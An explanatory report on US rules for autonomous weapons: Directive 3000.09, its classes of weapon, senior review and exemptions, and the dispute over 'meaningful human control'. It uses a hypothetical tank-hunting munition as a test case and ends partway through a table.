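# Human Control of Autonomous Weapons: Pentagon Rules, Advisory Boards and the Dispute over "Meaningful Human Control"

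## What autonomy in a weapon means, and who advises and who decides in the Pentagon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A few are decades old, and the best known of these are guns that shoot down missiles and aircraft approaching a ship. These older weapons operate mostly where there are few civilians and almost anything that fits the target description is a lawful target. Better sensors and machine learning now let weapons search for a wider range of targets in more crowded places. Governments, officers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much a person must still do when a machine picks the target.

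The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, reissued it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy allows the department to develop and use autonomous weapons, although news reports have often described the directive as a ban.

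### The steps of an attack

Soldiers break an attack into steps. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, gives a common version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A person or machine has to find an object, identify it and locate it precisely, follow it if it moves, select it for attack, fire at it, and check the effect.

"Select" covers the most steps. The lawyer Aurel Sari describes NATO's procedure for planned attacks in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and it filters possible targets in stages. NATO's political council first decides which kinds of target its forces may consider. Analysts build a file on each candidate, and reviewers check the intelligence, the law and the rules of engagement. Staff then rank the remaining candidates and pass an approved list to the units that will attack. Just before firing, the crew must still confirm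 that the target in front of them is the one on the list. The same tests apply in compressed form to targets that turn up unexpectedly.

Machines already do parts of target selection. The Pentagon's Project Maven uses computer vision to detect, classify and track objects in drone video and satellite pictures. Israel's Habsora system reportedly checks sources against each other, for instance to see whether a suspect telephone is at the address on file. Judging whether intelligence is credible has proved harder to automate, and Sari knows of no system that runs the whole selection process. Maven and Habsora are decision-support systems. They propose or rank targets, people approve them, and a separate weapon fires.

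An autonomous weapon typically takes over near the end of the targeting sequence. It compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of its target and attacks when the two match. People have already decided what counts as a match and where the weapon will search, so Sari argues that even at this stage target selection is never wholly automatic.

The distinction between software that advises and a weapon that acts may not last. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argue that a program that fuses sensor feeds, picks targets and assigns drones to them should count as an autonomous weapon when no person approves its choices. The Pentagon's definition depends on what the operator does, not on hardware, which supports their reading to some extent. But the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not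 weapon systems", so it covers a targeting program only if somebody first decides that the program is part of a weapon.

### Three classes of weapon

The definitions that most of the American debate relies on come from the glossary of the directive itself, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Journalists and academics more often speak of a person "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, meaning the cycle of decisions that leads to a shot. The Congressional Research Service matches the two vocabularies in roughly this way:

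| Pentagon class | What the operator does | Loop term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual target or specific group before the weapon engages it | In the loop | "Fire and forget" homing missile |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon, watches, and can stop an engagement | On the loop | Phalanx ship defence gun |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Activates the weapon and has no further part in the engagement | Out of the loop | Harpy munition |

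A semi-autonomous weapon such as a homing missile may track its target, time its attack and steer all the way in, provided that an operator chose the target. Some missiles lock on only after launch, when the seeker switches on in flight. The department still classes these as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target in its field of view. Nothing in the missile guarantees this, so the classification depends partly on the crew's procedure.

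The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Once the crew switches it on, it searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it hit, all without operator input. The crew can still halt it. The Pentagon classifies an operator-supervised weapon as autonomous because the machine selects the target, even if an operator can intervene.

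The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it attacks. From the early 1990s it could detect an enemy radar by its emissions and dive into it without anyone confirming the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) therefore calls it "arguably" an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. It is not publicly known whether the United States has a comparable weapon, and senior officials have neither confirmed nor ruled out that they are developing such weapons.

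A weapon's class also depends on how its owner operates it. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself and coordinate with other drones in a swarm. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator must still approve or abort each attack. That rule makes the Altius semi-autonomous, and removing it would put the same drone in another row of the table.

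In June 2026 a defence official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Three months earlier the Congressional Research Service (2026) had written that the directive's demand for human judgment does not mean a human in the loop. The directive's text supports the researchers' reading, since it sets out how officials are to approve weapons that select and engage targets on their own. Perhaps the official meant only that some person decides to launch and answers for the result. That would also be true of the Harpy, so a listener would learn very little from "in the loop" used in this sense.

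### A munition that hunts tanks

From here on, this report uses one imaginary weapon as a test case. An officer launches a loitering munition instructed to find and destroy any tank of a particular model within a 10 km by 10 km square, with a time limit of 30 minutes. The officer chooses the model, the square, the time limit and the moment of launch. The munition searches the ground, compares its camera images with a stored description of the tank, selects one vehicle and dives at it. At launch, nobody knows which tank it will hit or whether there is a tank in the square.

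By the Pentagon's definitions, this is an autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group". The Department of Defense says a particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but "a particular model of tank" is not. If the officer could watch the munition's video and call off the dive in time, the weapon would be operator-supervised but still autonomous.

The answer is less clear when a target group scatters after a commander selects it. In an example from Just Security, a reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade sends a swarm of drones after it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one. The commander did select that formation, but the drones would have to identify which tanks in the area had belonged to it.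 If they cannot, they are in practice attacking any tank they find. The glossary rules out a whole class of vehicle as a target group, but it does not settle how long a group stays "specific" after its members separate.

### What the law of war asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever weapon is used. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps that go with both rules. The most important here is the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva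 Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the duty also binds states as customary law. Article 36 requires states that have joined the protocol to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it. The Pentagon requires its own legal review whenever it buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

The tank-hunting munition raises a problem of timing. An enemy tank is clearly a military objective, but the one the munition finds may be standing beside a clinic, and the officer could not have known that at launch because nobody had yet found the tank. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva-based body that promotes these rules, suggests that the operator must finish verifying the target before launch. Sari argues instead that the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack, so it continues until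 the munition has found its tank. Proportionality must wait too, because an attacker can weigh civilian harm only against the value of a target already established as military. Under the Red Cross's view, the officer may launch only over ground known well enough to answer for anything the munition could find there. Sari's view leaves part of the duty to be carried out when only the machine is present, so somebody has to explain how a machine can fulfill it.

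### Who advises, who orders, who legislates

Three sorts of document shape what the Pentagon does about such weapons, and they differ greatly in force.

An advisory board is a committee of outside experts whose advice is not binding unless an official with authority adopts it. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel with many members from technology companies and universities, recommended five ethical principles for military AI, including that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles became binding in February 2020, when Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted a revised version by memorandum. Hicks then wrote them into the 2023 directive as a condition on the use of AI in weapons. The directive also sets up a working group on autonomous weapons. Like an advisory board, it only advises, but all its members must be federal employees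 or serving members of the armed forces.

Directive 3000.09 is internal Pentagon policy. It applies to the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and every other part of the department, and it requires them to put certain autonomous weapons through a senior review before development and again before fielding. The department's leaders can rewrite the directive, and the deputy secretary may waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, according to Breaking Defense. A president can also order an update sooner, as Donald Trump did in June 2026. His *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the secretary 90 days to issue an update to the directive and ordered a new review every year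 after that.

A statute binds the department, and no official there can repeal it. Congress usually acts through the annual defence authorisation act, one of the few bills it treats as compulsory. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the act for fiscal year 2026. Congress has so far mostly demanded information about autonomous weapons. The secretary must report any change to the directive within 30 days, notify Congress of waivers, and describe each year, until the end of 2029, which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and approved a draft that would turn the human-judgment standard and the review process into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

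Statute limits the defense secretary's power to reorganise the military. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. He cannot create a new unified combatant command on his own authority, so his staff have to ask Congress for it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes their planning memo of 30 November, which a reporter obtained. Under the memo, if Congress does not pass the legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

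### Two standards for the human part

Many supporters of a treaty want it to require meaningful human control. Under this standard, people must have enough understanding of an attack, influence over it and responsibility for it that the attack counts as theirs. According to The Cove, forty-two states backed the phrase in a joint statement at UN talks in September 2025, but they have not agreed on a definition that would settle whether the officer with the tank-hunting munition has enough understanding, influence and responsibility.

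The Pentagon requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. How much judgment is appropriate, and when it must be exercised, depends on the weapon and its use. An officer who launches a munition that selects a tank on its own could still meet this standard by studying the area, deciding that it is the right place and time to launch, and taking care to follow the law of war.

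## The Pentagon's rule: human judgment secured by design, testing and senior review

Directive 3000.09 sets rules for designing and testing weapons but does not specify how much human judgment is appropriate. For some autonomous weapons, it leaves that question to three senior officials, who must be satisfied that people can exercise enough judgment over what the weapon does. Critics doubt that this amounts to a standard, and whether they are right depends a good deal on the details of the text.

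### Duties that apply to every weapon

The design requirements apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that fit what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. For the tank-hunting munition, the limits are 30 minutes and the 10 km square. If it has not found a tank when the time runs out, it must end its search or contact the officer, and if the enemy is jamming its radio, it can only end its search.

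The Department of Defense sets no maximum for either limit. An officer could send the same munition over a square 100 km wide for six hours, and it would comply with this particular duty as long as it stayed within that area and time.

The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand. They must show which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, display the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. The services also certify that operators have had the right training, and review that training periodically so that crews and commanders know the limits of the weapon's autonomy, including when an enemy interferes with it.

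Testers must try out the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, and look for unexpected behaviour. If engineers change the weapon after its first operational tests, testers must check that the critical safety features still work. If a weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data.

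The purpose is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to attack, including excessive collateral damage. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains none.

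### Two rounds of approval

Every American weapon goes through tests and reviews. For certain autonomous weapons, the directive "requires something more", according to a Department of Defense news story on the 2023 update. The additional requirement is a senior review, which happens twice.

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding; at either stage, any one of them can stop it. Formal development begins with the decision to start engineering the product for a major programme, and after a preliminary design review for a smaller one. Fielding is when the department makes the weapon available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them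 before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

The reviewers work through a list of checks at each stage:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations with the real controls, doctrine and training have shown that they can |
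| Time and area | The weapon will stay within the intended limits, or stop or ask for input | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate check |
| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the chance and the consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
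| Training and controls | No separate check | Training is adequate and operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles | The weapon's use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

For the tank-hunting munition, the check on non-targets would probably be the hardest. Reviewers must assess its "target selection and engagement logic" together with the plan for using it. If the munition cannot recognise a clinic beside a tank, the plan has to make up for that, perhaps by restricting launches to uninhabited open country. The second round has no separate item for this risk, although the tests must be demanding enough to match the harm an unintended engagement could do.

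An approval also covers later versions of a weapon unless they "substantially differ" in their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures. If developers retrain a weapon's software every few weeks, people could disagree about whether the approval still applies, because updates that each change very little may together produce a weapon very different from the one reviewed.

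The review does not apply until a weapon is about to enter formal development. Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) of a persistent myth that the rule limits research, prototypes and experiments.

### Exemptions, waivers and the working group

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review if they have no mode in which they are meant to choose targets themselves. Two more exemptions cover operator-supervised weapons used for defence. The first is for protecting a base with people on it, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, against attacks that leave very little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. The second is for protecting deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. In both cases the weapon may select only equipment, not people, as targets. The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal,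 non-kinetic force to equipment, for example by jamming it. These weapons do not need an operator to supervise them.

Horowitz explains that ordinary reviews are enough for the defensive and non-lethal weapons, and that militaries have used the defensive kind for decades. Exempt weapons must still meet the design and testing requirements and pass a legal review. Officials must document why a weapon is exempt before formal development and again before fielding. A commander needs specific approval before using an exempt weapon outside its exemption. This matters for a drone like the Altius, whose classification depends on procedure.

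When there is an urgent military need, any one of the four officials who serve as reviewers may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The waiver covers only the approvals and the checks that go with them. The services must still meet the design and testing requirements and have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that they buy or modify, but no senior official has to verify that they have done so. The 2012 version barred the Department of Defense from waiving the legal review. The 2023 version omits that exception, but the legal review remains mandatory because a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, requires it.

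The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the reviewers. Its members come from the offices for policy, acquisition, research, law, AI and operational testing, and from four parts of the Joint Staff. A military service can ask the group whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems the review is likely to raise. Breaking Defense calls the group a central clearinghouse. Experts told the outlet that the rewrite as a whole was more helpful than intimidating to officials who work on robotic weapons.

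### Four weapons on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. One question is whether the weapon is for semi-autonomous use only, or close enough to one reviewers have already approved. The others are whether it fits either of the two defensive exemptions or the non-lethal one. If any answer is yes, the weapon goes through ordinary acquisition; otherwise it goes to the reviewers.

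Suppose a pilot chooses a tank and fires a homing missile at it. The missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the target, so it needs no senior review, even if its seeker uses the latest machine learning.

The Phalanx gun on a crewed destroyer is an autonomous weapon, but it is exempt from senior review because an operator supervises it, it fires at missiles and aircraft, and it protects a ship with people aboard. According to Horowitz, an operator normally controls the gun directly and switches to automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. US ships have recently used it in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. If the Navy put the gun on an uncrewed boat, the exemption for uncrewed vessels would apply instead. If the Navy sent that boat to hunt enemy craft, neither defensive exemption would apply.

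A drone that flies over enemy territory and jams any radar it finds is exempt from senior review, even if it selects its targets with nobody watching, because jamming is non-lethal and non-kinetic and a radar is equipment. The Harpy attacks the same radars with an explosive charge, so an American version would need senior review. Jamming can still endanger people, for instance if the radar also guides civilian aircraft, and the testing and legal requirements have to cover that risk.

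The tank-hunting munition qualifies for none of the four exemptions, assuming that nobody has approved something similar. It is not semi-autonomous, because a particular model of tank is not a "specific target group". It is also an offensive weapon, and it explodes. Giving the officer live video and an abort button would not exempt it, because operator supervision exempts only defensive weapons. The developers could avoid the review by limiting the munition to attacking a particular formation of tanks that someone had already found and selected, which would make it semi-autonomous even with the same sensors, software and warhead.

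### What changed in 2023

When the department released the new version, Horowitz told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He later explained that people had misread the old one. Campaigners outside the Pentagon seemed to think it was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside believed the directive banned autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine had also shown that jamming can cut the link to a remotely piloted drone, which makes autonomy more useful. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* also mentions technological advances and changes within the department.

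Horowitz's description is mostly fair. Both versions require appropriate levels of human judgment, two rounds of approval and a legal review, and neither prohibits any kind of weapon. But some of the changes affect what a developer can do.

Several of the 2023 changes made the rule stricter or clearer. The 2012 version required a weapon to stay within the operator's intended timeframe, and the 2023 version added geographic area. It also added a check on risk to non-targets and a duty to monitor fielded weapons for changes in their data and surroundings. The old text used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it. A developer could have argued that "all the tanks of this model in this square" was such a group, and that a tank-hunting munition was therefore semi-autonomous. The 2023 glossary rules out that argument.

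Other changes gave developers more room. The old defensive exemptions covered only bases and platforms with people on them, so an autonomous gun that protected an uncrewed ship would have needed senior review. The department also made a weaker but more honest promise about testing. In 2012 it said testing would "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated, and in 2023 it said testing would provide "sufficient confidence" that they do.

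The 2023 version also dropped a rule on lost communications. Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost its link must not start selecting targets that no authorised person had chosen. The practical difference may be small, because a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact counts as autonomous and has to go through the review. But the old rule specified exactly what a drone must not do when its link fails, and engineers now have to work that out from more general duties.

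The rewrite also removed the word "human" from several definitions, changing "human operator" to "operator" and "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change is less alarming than it looks.

Neither version forbids weapons that select people as targets, but both require senior review for lethal weapons that do so on their own. The 2012 text barred them from the defensive exemption, and the 2023 text has much the same effect because it limits the defensive exemptions to materiel targets. Horowitz thinks such a weapon would be harder to validate than one that attacks ships or planes, since it might have to determine whether a particular person is a combatant.

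### Why officials say "judgment" and not "control"

The official case starts from ordinary weapons such as artillery shells. Nobody can steer a shell after firing it, but the gunner and the commander decided to use force and are responsible for the result. Horowitz argues that "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than people have over many precision-guided weapons already in service, let alone unguided ones. He wants an informed person to decide to use force before the weapon starts operating, and to be accountable for that decision.

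Horowitz works through increasingly hard examples. In one, an air-to-air missile uses computer vision to find a target in a region where radios do not work. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can call it back. Horowitz sees the same human decisions here as with today's radar-guided missiles, only with a smarter seeker. In the next example, a commander sends an uncrewed combat aircraft into an active war zone to find and shoot down enemy bombers. The commander exercises judgment by approving that mission for that aircraft, after tests have shown that it can identify the bombers accurately. The hardest case is an autonomous tank, which could meet so many situations and targets that Horowitz expects close human oversight and a narrow mission. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to rely on judgment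 exercised in advance.

I find the first example hard to fault, but the comparison with existing weapons weakens as the search gets longer and wider. A pilot who fires a radar-guided missile usually has a particular aircraft in mind, while the commander who sends out the bomber-hunter has only a description of a target and a reason to expect targets that fit it. The officer with the tank-hunting munition is in the same position, and the ground is much more cluttered than the sky.

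Horowitz also wants officials to stop referring to a human "in the loop", because the phrase blurs the difference between authorising an operation and approving each shot. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, where a 2022 policy review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use them.

American diplomats have taken this case to Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that more than 70 states at the March 2026 session supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The US delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

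The delegation bases its case on the same three arguments each time. The first is that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, in telling combatants from civilians, weighing expected harm and taking precautions. The second is that fixed standards would hold back forces whose opponents have no such limits. The third is that people remain responsible throughout a weapon's life, from the commander who sets the mission to the lawyer who reviews the design.

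The argument that requiring human control would make weapons less effective is strongest against a rule that a person must approve every shot, which would make Phalanx useless against a large missile attack. It is less convincing against "context-appropriate" control, the phrase states were actually discussing, because such control could be loose for a gun on a ship and tight for a munition over a city. The Lieber Institute illustrates the American position with almost the same contrast, saying that a counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a complex urban area. The two sides seem closer on how control should vary with a weapon's surroundings than on whether a treaty should require it.

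The US government uses the idea of control in its own policy. The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The updated directive must be consistent with that policy. Horowitz's missile, which nobody can call back after launch, would meet the definition only if changes made before the next launch count as corrective action. The existing AI principle that people must be able to switch off a misbehaving system raises the same difficulty.

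The Lieber Institute article goes further, interpreting the directive to require that commanders and operators be able to intervene in and override a weapon when necessary. The directive does not support so strong a reading, because it treats weapons with an override as one kind of autonomous weapon and sets out a procedure for approving the others.

### The objection that "appropriate" is undefined

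Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the Pentagon is serious about having policies and processes for these weapons. But it judges the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns, and objects that "appropriate" is undefined. It is right about the definition. The glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding", but not the policy's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

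Officials reply that they deliberately left the right level of judgment undefined. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement that this level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. American diplomats still say so in Geneva, and add that the level can differ even between functions of a single weapon.

This is a good reason not to set one level for everything, but it does not explain why the department could not set minimum levels for particular uses. For example, it could require any weapon searching for targets in a town to have an operator who can stop it. The Lieber Institute similarly recommends minimum review procedures and tiers of control for high-risk functions. It warns that without them, the flexible standard may become "more formal than substantive". It cites Gaza, where Israeli operators reportedly approved targets suggested by software after very little checking,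 but acknowledges that Israel's systems and rules differ from American ones.

As an example of a weapon the standard would keep out, Horowitz gives one that nobody could use lawfully, which would fail the legal review. But the law already excludes that weapon, and he says himself that the directive mostly gathers requirements that any weapon should meet. If "appropriate" keeps out only unlawful weapons, it adds nothing to the law. A better defence is that the checks give the word the content it lacks. A munition that could not keep to a time limit ought to fail the review even if it had some lawful use, and so should one whose operators could not tell which functions were switched on.

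That gives the standard some content, but mostly about whether the weapon does what its operators intend, and much less about how much they must know when they decide what it should do. For the tank-hunting munition, the directive does not specify whether the officer must have looked at the square that morning or could rely on a map from last year. The three reviewers would have to decide what knowledge is enough. The directive does not require them to publish their reasons, so people outside the Pentagon cannot learn from past decisions what "appropriate" has meant in practice.

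### Definitions that fit some current weapons badly

Noah Tan argues in Just Security that the Pentagon's classes are sound enough but need an update because some weapons now fall between them. The scattered tank formation is one of his examples. Another is Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine sent quadcopter drones against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones carried enough AI to adjust their course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact.

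Those drones look semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, which allow such a weapon to prioritise among targets once an operator has selected the group. But a drone that chooses one aircraft from a row of parked bombers does much the same as a munition that chooses one tank in a square, except that a person has seen that the bombers are there. That difference is important and a defensible place to draw the line, but it matters less when the sighting is old or the targets can move. The directive sets no limit on how old a sighting may be.

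Software presents a larger problem because some systems are hard to place in any of the Pentagon's three classes. Tan cites the company Scale AI, which promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and offer commanders courses of action. The CSIS proposal to count targeting software as a weapon would mean changing doctrine and training as well as the definition.

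A small change in the 2023 glossary may have made this harder. In 2012, target selection meant the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. It now means the "identification" of a target for engagement. A program that lists targets for officers to approve doesn't determine that any will be engaged, but it arguably identifies them for engagement. The directive still doesn't class such programs as autonomous if an operator retains the decision to select. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls a "big change".

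Horowitz told NOTUS in June 2026 that his office had drafted the current text so that it could adapt to new technology. It can probably adapt to new weapons, since its definitions do not depend on any particular machine. Better wording could settle the case of the scattered tanks. But the current text does not cover planning software, and no interpretation of it would change that.

The rewrite that the president ordered in June 2026 could address these gaps or loosen the rules. The White House memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rewrite in 90 days. He feared that hastily fielded weapons could kill American troops or civilians in countries that host US bases. An adversary might even trick a weapon into doing so, hoping that the host country would then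 close the bases. Horowitz was less worried, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders still have only the 2023 version.

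## The advisory boards' case: use more autonomy, and earn trust through engineering

The AI principles in the 2023 directive came from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outsiders. By then, the older Defense Science Board had written two long reports on autonomy. Both boards wanted the Pentagon to use more of the technology. They also thought that officers and operators often had good reason to distrust it, and that better design and testing could make it more trustworthy.

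### How a board gets its questions, members and influence

The Defense Science Board has advised on new military technology since the late 1950s, according to Zenko in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*. A study begins when a senior official sends the board written questions, called terms of reference. The board forms a task force of members and other specialists, who hear briefings for some months and then send the official a report. The report carries a notice that it does not necessarily state the Defense Department's position.

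The questions put to the boards did much to determine their answers. Under the terms of reference in the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012), the first study had to look for "missed opportunities", chances to apply autonomy more aggressively, and ways to cut the cost of weapons and the number of people near the front. It also had to examine vulnerabilities, testing and what enemies might do with the same technology. For the second study, the under secretary for acquisition asked in November 2014 which problems the Pentagon had to solve to use autonomy more widely. Neither study was asked whether there are attacks that a machine should never carry out, so the lack of an answer tells us little about what the members thought.

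Members come from universities, laboratories and companies, or are retired military officers. The 2012 panel had twelve members, including two retired generals, a retired admiral, the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, an engineer who studies how people work with automation. The 2016 study had nearly sixty members.

An advisory board has influence when an official likes its advice. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who chaired the Defense Innovation Board, was proud of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. According to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*, he said the board had "a little bit of a role in suggesting and promoting" it.

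### Why the 2012 task force found autonomy underused

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* dates from July 2012, four months before the first version of Directive 3000.09. It calls any capability autonomous if people have delegated it to the machine, so a drone's ability to land itself counts. Most of its examples concern flying, navigating and sorting data, and few concern choosing targets.

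Software could already take off and land an aircraft, follow a planned route, and bring a drone home if it lost its radio link, but the services used these functions on only some drones. The task force estimated that automating takeoff and landing for the Predator, then the best-known armed drone, could save 30% of its operating costs. Small drones that soldiers launched in the field often took two people, one to fly and one to watch the video. With existing software, one soldier could have run several of them part-time by telling each to find a certain type of object in a certain area. This is much like the instruction an officer gives the tank-hunting munition, but the soldier's drone would only report what it found.

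The task force blamed the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan for much of the problem. The Pentagon had rushed drones into combat without enough training, spare parts or agreed ways of using them, and crews often learned to operate them while fighting. No unmanned autonomous system had completed formal operational testing before the services sent it to the field. Operators did not trust the machines to behave as intended, and poor design justified their distrust.

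Badly added autonomy also created work. The services had planned for 20 continuous drone patrols but faced demand for 85, and a single patrol could need 170 people to support it. The Predator gathered so much video that the number of analysts had to grow by 30%, yet only 5% of its data reached soldiers on foot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* identifies a more serious problem, that brittle designs (ones that work well in expected conditions and badly outside them) had created new kinds of failure, some of which ended in friendly-fire deaths. The task force's sources on this point included research on the Patriot missile.

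The task force thought some of the reluctance came from a misunderstanding. It said the word "autonomy" made people imagine computers taking uncontrolled action, when in fact "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level". This is true even of the Harpy, as is the defence official's "always in the loop", so it does little to reassure anyone worried about what happens after launch.

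### Why it rejected "levels of autonomy"

In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan developed a scale for NASA to describe how a person and a computer are sharing a task at a given moment. The armed services turned such scales into roadmaps for moving vehicles from one level of autonomy to the next. The task force found that the services had spent a good deal of time and money on competing definitions, and told them to stop.

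It had two main objections. A vehicle performs many functions at once, and people may control some of them closely while leaving others to the computer, so no single level describes it. That division also changes during a mission. The tank-hunting munition steers itself throughout, but the officer makes all the important decisions before launch and the machine selects the target afterward, so any single number for its autonomy would average very different divisions of control.

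The second objection was that levels draw engineers' attention to the machine. Engineers trying to reach level six build the functions that define it, and may neglect the displays and tools that show an operator whether the mission is going as planned. The services then fill the gaps with extra people. The task force also thought that talk of levels encouraged an "us versus the computer" attitude among commanders. It proposed treating every system as a team instead, since there are no fully autonomous machines "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

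Most of this criticism does not apply to the directive's three classes of weapon, although they look a little like levels. The classes depend only on target selection and the operator's role in it. They were also meant to determine which weapons need approval, whereas the services were using levels to decide what to build. The criticism does apply to anyone who reads the classes as a scale of danger, because a semi-autonomous missile whose crew works from a bad target list may be worse for civilians than an autonomous gun on a ship.

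### The three-part framework

In place of levels, the task force proposed that designers examine each system from three sides.

They would look first at who uses it. A drone's pilot steers the vehicle and its sensors, a section leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a commander decides what the mission is for and what to do if it goes wrong. Each of these jobs can go to a person, a computer or both. In 2012, most autonomy was used for the pilot's job, although software could also have helped commanders match dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets.

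They would then consider how the right division of work between people and machines may change during a mission. Before launch, planners can set limits on what the machine may do. During the mission, software can check for signs that the plan no longer fits. Afterwards, it can sort the data and land the aircraft.

The last step was to examine five trade-offs that designers make, knowingly or not. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the tank-hunting munition.

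| Trade-off | What designers balance | Typical failure | A question about the munition |
|---|---|---|---|
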